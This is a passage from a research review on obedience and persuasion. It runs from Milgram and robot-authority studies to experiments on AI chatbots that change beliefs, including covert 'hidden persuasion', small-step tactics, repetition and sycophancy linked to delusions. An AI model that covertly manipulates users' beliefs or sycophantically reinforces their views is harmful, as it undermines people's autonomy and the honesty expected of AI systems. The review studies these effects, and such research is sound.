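Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known evidence on authority. An experimenter told participants, who believed they were helping with research on learning, to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases, starting with a request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock, according to the British Psychological Society.

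Ethical rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment, so researchers stop early. Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released, and found that 70% of people were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) used only the first ten switches with 80 participants in Poland, and 90% pressed all ten. These studies show that people still obey in the early stages, but not how many would continue to the highest voltage.

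Psychologists disagree about why people continue. Milgram thought they hand over responsibility to someone in charge and obey. Haslam and Reicher argue that participants identify with the science and continue because they think the research is worthwhile. They point out that in Burger's study nobody went on after the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order. This supports their view, but not strongly, because people heard the fourth phrase only after they had already resisted three times. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) questions whether obedience depends on a prestigious institution or a research justification.

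Russell and Künstler (2024) emphasise embarrassment as a reason participants kept going. To stop, most had to defy the experimenter to his face, and Milgram noted that they dreaded seeming arrogant and rude. On average, about 55% of people went to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping required such a clash, compared with about 11% in versions where it didn't.

If people keep following instructions because refusing is embarrassing, a robot should get much less obedience, since few people worry about being rude to one. If they do it because they believe they are serving science, it should matter little whether a person or a robot reads out the instructions, as long as a university is behind them.

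### Robots that tell people to carry on

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a robot act as the experimenter for 20 people and a professor for 20 others. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* adds that the other four refused between the seventh and ninth buttons.

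The equal rates seem to count against the embarrassment explanation, but groups of 20 are too small to show that a robot and a professor have the same authority. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points in the robot's favour to 21 in the professor's. Participants also knew they were in a university's experiment, so the experimenters' authority extended to the robot.

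Robots do worse when the task has no dramatic purpose. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), people changed the extensions of computer files one by one while either a humanoid robot or a person supervised them. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, the supervisor encouraged anyone who stopped for more than ten seconds. In the study, 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. On average, people changed 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human.

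*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people would continue a task after they wanted to stop. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach who commented on their results. The first four times they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's. The fifth request ended the session. The table shows how many minutes people practised between their first and fifth requests.

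| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao (a small humanoid robot) | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter (a humanoid robot about six feet tall) | not tested | 7.8 |

Most people kept practising when a robot asked, but for less than half as long as when a human asked. They worked about as accurately for either. A human appearance made no difference, as a disguised vacuum cleaner was as effective as the humanoid robots. Neither size nor military training made the robots more effective. Some participants complained that the coach's feedback was useless, which may have damaged the robots' standing more than the human's.

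These figures don't separate the effect of authority from the effect of simply being asked. People who had asked to stop went on for about ten minutes, so the robots' requests evidently had some effect. But no group saw the same words as a plain message on the screen, which would have been the bare-request control. If a message alone had also kept people going for ten minutes, the robots' authority would have added nothing, and the human's would have added at least eleven minutes.

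A chatbot has no body and usually no position of authority, so it is even less like Milgram's experimenter than these robots are. Its influence depends on seeming to know the answer. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people who disagreed with a single AI gave way between a third and just over half of the time. They gave way most often on predictions about income, where they were most inclined to think the AI knew better. This was fairly sensible, because the AI was right 70% of the time and people's own first predictions were right 64% of the time. The study had no human adviser with the same record, so we can't tell from it whether an AI's expertise sways people more or less than a person's.

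Giving orders may remove that advantage. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, some commands and threats provoked fear and reactance, the urge to resist pressure. An AI will probably get more compliance by giving advice than by giving orders, unless an employer or a university has put it in charge.

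## Moving a belief by small steps within one conversation

A persuader without a crowd or authority to appeal to can try to change someone's belief in small steps. The claim is that a person who would reject a position far from their own can come to accept it through intermediate ones, each close to what they believe at that point. This differs from the petition experiments, which used a series of promises to lead people to an action that many already favoured, because here the persuader wants to change the belief itself.

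The claim that small steps help is true only if people who pass through the intermediate positions end up closer to the final one than people who hear equally good arguments for it from the start. Showing that people change their minds during a conversation is not enough to establish this.

### Social judgement theory

The reasoning comes from social judgement theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in the early 1960s. They proposed that people judge a new position by comparing it with their own. A person finds positions in their range of acceptance reasonable and those in their range of rejection unreasonable, and has no firm reaction to those in the range of non-commitment between the two. People also see acceptable positions as closer to their own view than they are, and unacceptable ones as further away.

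Suppose Ana rates her support for banning cars from her city centre at 20 out of 100. She accepts positions within 15 points of her own, is undecided about those 15 to 35 points away, and rejects anything further. Any message she doesn't reject moves her a third of the way towards the position it argues for. These numbers are invented to show how the steps are meant to work.

A campaigner who argues for a full ban, at 80, is 60 points away from Ana and gets nowhere. A more patient one starts with car-free Sundays:

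| Proposal | Its position | Distance from Ana's view | Ana's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free Sundays | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Car-free weekends | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| No through traffic | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Full ban | 80 | 30 | 60 |

This works only if Ana's ranges shift as her belief does. If she still rejects everything above 55, as she did at the start, the second proposal fails and no series of messages can move her past 55.

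The example also shows that the persuader should choose the most distant position that Ana won't reject, rather than the smallest step. A proposal 3 points away from her view would move her by only 1 point.

How distant that is depends on how people respond to positions in their range of non-commitment, and three mathematical models based on the theory differ on this. In *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), persuasion is strongest in that range. *Modelling Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Hypergraphs* (2020) assumes that positions there have no effect. According to *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013), people may be drawn towards positions near the edge of their range of acceptance, but positions in the middle of the range of non-commitment are unlikely to change their minds. If only acceptable positions work, the campaigner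 has to stay within 15 points of Ana, and getting her to 60 takes eight messages instead of four.

People who are personally involved in an issue also have narrower ranges of acceptance and non-commitment, so a persuader would need to move them in smaller steps.

### How distance affects persuasion

In a 1966 experiment, Bochner and Insko gave students an essay recommending anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. Opinions changed most at one hour when the essay was attributed to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and at three hours when it was attributed to the director of a YMCA. Students resisted the most extreme advice, but the limit was far from what they believed, and a more credible source could push it further. On a question like this, a single message that argues for a large change should work better than one that argues for a small change.

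The evidence for the theory is also uneven. According to the 2013 modeling paper, it is strongest for the ranges of acceptance and non-commitment, and the findings are statistical tendencies. But small steps are needed only if people reject distant positions, and that part of the theory has less support.

Recent evidence on AI persuasion doesn't suggest that the distance between a person's view and the AI's is much of an obstacle. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, a conversation with a persuasive AI moved people an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the AI's position. Those who disagreed had more room to move, and many may have disagreed only mildly. Still,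 if people generally rejected positions they disagreed with, the effect on this group should have been smaller than average.

### Small steps in dishonesty

The experiments that vary step size most directly are about cheating. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, with an estimate of the amount, in each of 16 rounds. Participants could reject the estimate, or sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10% and earn 4% of the estimated amount.

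For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen the jump approved 24%.

Participants could approve an estimate without believing it. Approving a false $14 estimate paid 56 cents and carried a one in ten chance of a $5 fine, so someone who knew it was false would still profit slightly on average. Gino and Bazerman therefore ran a second study, in which 74 people saw the inflated estimates, then made their own and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually guessed $11.14 on average, while those who had seen an abrupt rise guessed $10.23. The gradual increase had moved people a little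 over a quarter of the way from $10 to $14.

Even if we accept the result, step size may not explain it. The abrupt group saw ten accurate estimates before the jump, so they had much more practice at recognising what $10 in pennies looks like.

A direct replication of one of the studies also failed to confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in it, reported this in 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he no longer stands by the paper, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had access to the raw data. The replication is probably the one that FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* lists under Fong and colleagues (2025).

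Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, studied people's own cheating when the rewards or opportunities for it rose either gradually or abruptly to the same final level. People in the gradual condition cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, which means finding justifications that make an act feel acceptable. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed published data rather than running a new test, and found that gradual change also made people more likely to end up cheating at every opportunity.

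Four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found that people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already taken part in minor corruption. Nils Köbis, who led the research, suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* that people may be reluctant to act corruptly several times in a row, whereas a sudden opportunity requires only one bad decision.

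Many people don't escalate. In one experiment from *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, 68% of those who deceived another player in the first round sent the same message in the second, and everyone who had been honest stayed honest.

The evidence that small steps lead people into dishonesty is mixed. It is even weaker as evidence about persuasion, because nobody in these experiments argued for anything and the main result on belief comes from a paper that one of its two authors has disowned.

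### A conversation compared with a written message

A leaflet has to make the same case to everyone. If it argues for car-free weekends, it may suit a reader whose support is at 30, go too far for one at 10 and hold back one at 70. A chatbot can ask for a person's view, answer their objection and choose its next argument to fit. If Ana says that her disabled father needs to be driven to his doctor, the chatbot can suggest an exemption for disabled people. This answers her objection and also gives her a milder position to agree to, so if she changes her mind, it is hard to tell which of the two persuaded her.

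Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation persuades more than a single message by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than its message did, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. This works out to about 7 points for the messages and 10 for the conversations, so a short text had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

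The participants who had a conversation also spent much longer on the issue. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A longer message might have closed some of the gap.

Smaller studies have not always found that conversation works better than a single message. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered a controversial topic by either reading one AI-written statement or debating with a chatbot, which in one condition had personal information about them. Their opinions barely shifted. But with about 90 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't contradict the larger experiments.

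The chatbot's position shifted more than people's did, and it shifted towards theirs. This would be a serious problem for a persuader meant to lead someone step by step. A chatbot that offers Ana car-free Sundays may be taking a first step towards a full ban, or it may just be giving in.

Starting from the person's own view helps less than we might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to draw out people's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing. These models were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the person, such as their initial rating and their reasons for it, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. A persuader needs to know where the person starts in order to plan its steps, but the researchers hadn't told these models to use the information for such planning.

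### Belief after each message

If people move by small steps, their belief should shift a little after each message. Most experiments measure opinions only before and after the conversation, so they can't show whether this happens. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Most conversations in the standard version had four turns.

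Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. For 44 people, ratings barely changed. For the other 40, ratings shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back and levelled off. The average final shifts were 0.04 and 0.44, apparently as fractions of the full scale, which would be 4 and 44 points out of 100.

Among the people who changed their minds, the first messages produced most of the change, and later ones added little or reversed some of it. This differs from the steady climb in Ana's example. But GPT-5 had no instructions to proceed by steps, so the experiment shows how people respond to ordinary AI persuasion rather than to a deliberate step-by-step approach. The two groups may also be less distinct than they look, because the sorting method produces two groups even when people vary smoothly between the extremes.

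Asking for a rating each time may have affected participants' beliefs. Someone who has just rated their belief at 30 may want to stay consistent with that answer, or may notice how far they have moved from their first one.

In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment on eating habits, by contrast, people who talked to a single AI persuader reported that their acceptance of its argument rose gradually over the five turns. However, they rated their acceptance afterwards and may have remembered a smoother change than they experienced. Few people start out rejecting the idea that they should eat better, so the participants may not have needed intermediate positions anyway.

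A chatbot could also win agreement to one supporting belief at a time, rather than to milder versions of the conclusion, and mention the conclusion only at the end. Moore and colleagues built a simulated person with linked beliefs. If an argument convinces it that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, it also becomes readier to believe that social media are making people stupid. An AI judge rated the simulation about as human-like as real participants (81 against 80 out of 100), but that doesn't prove it changes its beliefs for the same reasons people do.

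### Separating steps from information and answers

A conversation could be more persuasive than a written message for at least three reasons:

- More information: the AI has time to present more facts.
- Answers to objections: the AI deals with the doubts this person has.
- Small steps: the AI gets agreement to nearby positions before moving on to distant ones.

Information probably explains part of conversation's advantage over a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the average conversation in their experiments contained 5.6 claims. Even if the written message had contained no claims, that difference would account for about 1.7 points, or roughly half of the advantage. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average, and the researchers did not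 add facts one at a time.

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay and colleagues (2022) came closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of answering objections. They wrote replies to common objections to genetically modified organisms. Some people saw all the replies at once, while others used a simple chatbot to choose the ones most relevant to them. Both formats made attitudes much more favourable, and there was no evidence that the chatbot worked better than the list. People with the most negative attitudes changed the most, which again suggests that the distance between people's initial views and the message was not much of a barrier. But this chatbot offered only prepared replies, whereas a language model can answer objections that nobody anticipated.

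No published experiment appears to have randomly varied step size with an AI persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned models to one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral arguments and pointing to other people's agreement, but none of these set how far each argument should be from the person's current view. An experiment with four groups could separate the explanations:

| What people receive | What it adds to the row above |
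|---|---|
| A short written message for the final position | |
| A long written message for the final position, with as many facts as a conversation | More information |
| A conversation that argues for the final position throughout | Answers to the person's own objections |
| A conversation that argues for nearer positions first | Small steps |

The two conversations would need to be the same length and contain the same number of facts. Otherwise, a chatbot that spends its first few messages on car-free Sundays might do worse because it has less time to argue for the full ban. The third row adds more than answers, because people in a conversation also write their own arguments, which can change their minds.

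Everyone should rate the final position at the end. A chatbot that gets Ana to agree to car-free weekends has made progress only if she has also become more favourable to a full ban. She may instead feel that weekends are a fair compromise and resist going further.

Detecting a small effect of step size would take thousands of participants. Simulated participants would be much cheaper, but Moore and colleagues found that those simulated by ordinary language models did not change their beliefs the way real people do.

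The researchers could also ask people beforehand which positions they find acceptable and which they reject. According to social judgement theory, small steps should help with people who reject the final position. For people who are undecided about it, arguing for it from the start should work at least as well.

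## Belief change over repeated conversations

Many people talk to the same chatbot week after week. If one conversation shifts a belief a little, a series of them might shift it a long way, in two ways. Hearing a claim again may make it feel truer, an effect psychologists have studied for decades, though mostly with single sentences rather than conversations. Small changes may also add up from one conversation to the next, which depends first on how much of each change lasts until the next conversation.

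### Repeated claims feel truer

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe repeated statements. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments on it, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge obscure statements, such as a claim about the wives of men jailed for drunkenness in Malaysia. Two and four weeks later, the participants judged some of the statements again, mixed with new ones. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether the statements were true or false.

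The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This doesn't depend on the speaker being human, so the effect should also occur with a chatbot.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing, they found an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Since g is almost the same as d, this is close to the median effect in social psychology. The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), covered 51 studies and estimated the effect at 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the method. The effect has therefore held up well, though the new estimate is slightly smaller.

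The conditions that weaken the effect of repetition matter more for chatbots. Repetition had little effect later (g = 0.10) when people judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, compared with 0.47 when they read it passively. Someone who argues with a chatbot about a claim is judging it, so repetition may have little effect on them, while someone who skims past the same claim in an answer about holiday plans is more exposed. The protection from judging a claim at the start seems to last only about two days.

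A chatbot would not need to repeat a claim word for word. The effect was at least as large when the second statement reworded the first, though only 16 of the 366 estimates came from such tests. News headlines produced a smaller effect (0.17) than trivia, perhaps because people read them more warily.

Each further repetition of a claim adds less to its perceived truth. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, a 2020 study repeated statements up to 27 times, and the largest gain came at the second encounter. The effect may also fade with time. Henderson tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found a smaller effect at longer delays, but Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern across studies. A chatbot that keeps mentioning a claim can probably make it seem somewhat more plausible, but most of that gain comes early.

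### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

In their experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The researchers had run contests between AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters. In September 2026, about ten months later for most participants and five for some, they asked about the same issues again, and 2,782 people answered. The table shows the effects on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

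| Persuader | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Months later, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. These shares are too uncertain to show that AI's influence fades more slowly, but its arguments do not seem to wear off faster than a human's. An effect that lasts this long is also less likely to come only from people telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The follow-up was not preregistered, though it used the statistical models from the original plan.

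In the Save the Children experiment, the effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. People received a new £1 bonus and chose how much to give, and those who had talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser did not give a detectably larger share than those who had talked about something neutral. This fits the petition experiments, in which a chatbot got signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause. A conversation can get someone to act without changing the opinions that guide what they do later.

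Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer than changes in political opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the drop was just as large two months later. The shorter follow-up can't fully explain the difference, because more than half of the change in opinions on political issues had disappeared after one month.

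Whether a change in belief lasts probably depends partly on the subject. Views on tax or immigration depend on values and the latest news, and people keep hearing arguments from both sides. But someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear a rebuttal. The AI in Costello and colleagues' experiment also answered the reasons each person had given for their belief, whereas the political conversations started from a position the researchers had chosen.

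The way researchers measured belief may matter too. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of why these conversations work, points out that the statement people rate often includes the evidence they cited. Suppose a man cites the flag's apparent waving as evidence that the moon landings were faked. An AI explains the flag, and he lowers his rating of a statement that mentions it. He may have conceded only that the flag is bad evidence and still believe the landings were faked. Such a narrow concession could easily last two months. To find out how much of the contrast is real, researchers would need to measure both kinds of belief with the same type of question and after the same delay.

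Other follow-ups fall between these results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the average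 was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned.

The paper describes the effect as growing, but the ratings after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly. The chatbot's effect is also hard to separate from ordinary drift, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people answer a second time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a comparison with equally extreme ratings that the chatbot did not try to change would be more convincing. The study's 47 participants are also too few to overturn the findings of the larger political studies.

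### What repeated conversations could add up to

Suppose an AI argues for the same policy once a month, and each conversation has its own effect that fades independently of the others. The decay figures then give a rough total for someone who has just finished an eleventh conversation:

- Today's conversation contributes 12.9 points.
- Last month's contributes about 5.0 points, if 39% of its effect remains.
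- The one from ten months ago contributes 1.9 points.
- The eight in between each contribute something from 1.9 to 5.0 points.

The total is between 35 and 60 points. Someone who started at 50 on a 100-point scale would end up between 85 and 110. The top of that range is above the scale's maximum, so the effects can't be fully independent for everyone.

Even if conversations build on one another, later ones should add less. For example, each might move people by a fixed share of the remaining distance to 100. If the first moved someone from 50 to 62.9, about a quarter of that distance, the second would add 9.6 points and the third 7.1, if none of the effect faded.

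The effects of repeated conversations might also not accumulate. If the AI repeats the same facts each month, it may only remind people of what they have forgotten, and their beliefs would never move much further than they did the first time. People may also tire of the subject or prepare better counterarguments. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues that measured belief after every message, most of the change came early, which suggests that an AI can use up its best arguments quickly.

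A year of monthly conversations might move someone 13 points or several times as far, and we can't determine which from the durability results. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions their persuasion contests leave open. A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, three or ten conversations on one issue, with everyone's last conversation in the same week. Otherwise, people who had more conversations would also have had a more recent one.

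### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing repeated persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used an unmodified chatbot. A second group used one with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

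| | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

The hidden persuasion had a barely significant effect, about a tenth as large as that of a single conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

Those weekly results are weak evidence against accumulation, because people heard so few arguments about basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, it had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and a few suggested questions about money to every version of the app, and the share reached 60% by the end. On average, people heard two or three short arguments in eight weeks. The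 sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but their opinions changed no more. The difference was only about one conversation, so this is weak evidence about what ten or twenty would do.

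Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap. People answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as that of the political conversations with GPT-4o, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month. The hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.10 among people whose chats gave the AI an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those whose chats gave it an opening in the last week. This comparison is only suggestive because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about, but it is consistent with brief mentions wearing off within days.

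The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot that waits for natural openings gets few chances to persuade, and that brief arguments have little lasting effect. It doesn't show what would happen if people chose to discuss the same issue at length every week.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same AI model in four weekly sessions of ten turns. After each session, they rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion. But no group discussed something neutral for comparison, so some of the reported change might have happened without the AI. The sample is also selective, since it includes only people who completed all four sessions with usable answers, fewer than a third of the 2,644 who registered.

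### Month-long trials of chatbot use

Most of the longer trials measure how people feel about chatbots rather than what chatbots persuade them to believe. One of the best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use each week. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support from the AI changed their preferences even when they had not chosen to seek it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked for advice on five consecutive days, and a model that used personal information changed their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. None of these results shows whether people's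 opinions on other subjects change over time.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured a belief. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

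After four weeks, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had used the warm versions than among those who had used the cold ones. In the study with a single conversation, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that an impression of one chatbot becomes a belief about AI in general only after repeated contact.

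This is the best sign so far that a belief can grow through repeated use, but a single conversation may have had the same effect and then faded. People in the single-conversation study answered the final questions a month after that conversation, whereas the others had been chatting until the end. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other.

Repeated contact can also weaken a persuader's charm. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth. A technique that relies on people liking the chatbot may weaken over time, even as they come to expect the conversations. People were also twice as likely to say an optional goodbye to the model after a month as after one conversation, which seems to conflict with Heyselaar's suggestion that people treat machines socially only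 while the machines are new.

### Feedback between human and AI judgements

Small changes did build up in a series of experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. The first one worked like this:

1. Fifty people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
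2. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on those answers. It exaggerated the slight bias and answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. New participants judged 300 sets of faces. Each time they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

The important measure is people's first answer, given before they saw the AI's view of that set. If that answer shifts, people are doing more than copying. Other groups saw answers from people instead of the AI, or saw a false label. Each group had 50 people.

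| Source of the answers | Label people saw | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Humans | Human | No significant rise | No significant rise |

People gradually learned the AI's bias. The AI influenced them more than other people did, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because it was labeled as an AI. The label had the opposite effect in Kleinert and colleagues' study on closeness, where people responded less warmly to the same words when told they came from an AI. People may find a machine less friendly than a person but still trust it more to judge a grid of faces.

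The same learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their estimates became more biased over time with a biased algorithm and steadily more accurate with one that gave correct answers. In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed White men 85% of the time. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager from a set of photographs.

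In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people made hundreds of quick judgements on which they had no firm opinion, and the AI gave an answer each time without arguing for it. In the basic-income experiment, people heard two or three arguments about a policy. Glickman and Sharot's results therefore suggest that repeated influence can build up when exposure is frequent and people have little else to base their judgements on, but they don't suggest that a chatbot can gradually weaken a political belief in the same way.

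### Agreeable chatbots and delusions

A chatbot can also keep agreeing with what a user already thinks, a tendency called sycophancy. This could create a loop in which the user states a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues as pivotal evidence on the social effects of sycophancy. In the study, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again.

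That last result matters for repeated influence because someone who enjoys hearing that they are right will raise the subject themselves, whereas the hidden persuader in Velez and colleagues' experiment struggled to find openings. But agreement strengthens the view a person already holds, so it would not help a persuader who wants to change that view. The result also comes from a study of quarrels with other people, so it doesn't show that agreement produces false beliefs about the world.

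Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions while spending long periods with a chatbot that encouraged those delusions. These reports show that this can happen, and the chat logs may show how the chatbot responded at each stage, but they don't establish how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less, see fewer people and spend more time online, so the long conversations could be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause.

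Trials can miss rare harms. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in emotional health between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones over a month, but they studied the general population and note that reports of mental health crises point to a danger for vulnerable users. Even if a trial of 2,028 people produced no delusions, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 1 in 700 of them would be about 1.3 million people.

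A trial large enough to detect delusions this rare would be impractical, and deliberately encouraging them would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare the chat logs of people who became delusional with those of equally heavy users who did not, starting before the first symptoms. If the chatbot had been more agreeable to the first group before their symptoms began, it would be harder to argue that their long conversations were only a symptom.

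## Technique or information: what makes chatbots persuasive

Compliance techniques may contribute little when a chatbot changes someone's mind. A chatbot can write a page of relevant facts almost instantly, which no canvasser can do, and people may find those facts convincing. If so, the number of claims it fits into a conversation would matter much more than stories, promises or appeals to what other people think.

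If technique matters most, telling a chatbot to use a good technique should make it more persuasive, and professional persuaders should be able to match it. If information matters most, telling the chatbot to supply facts should work better than any other instruction, and a chatbot limited to writing as little and as slowly as a person should lose its advantage. Researchers have tested all four predictions, mostly by measuring opinions rather than compliance.

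### Eight sets of instructions

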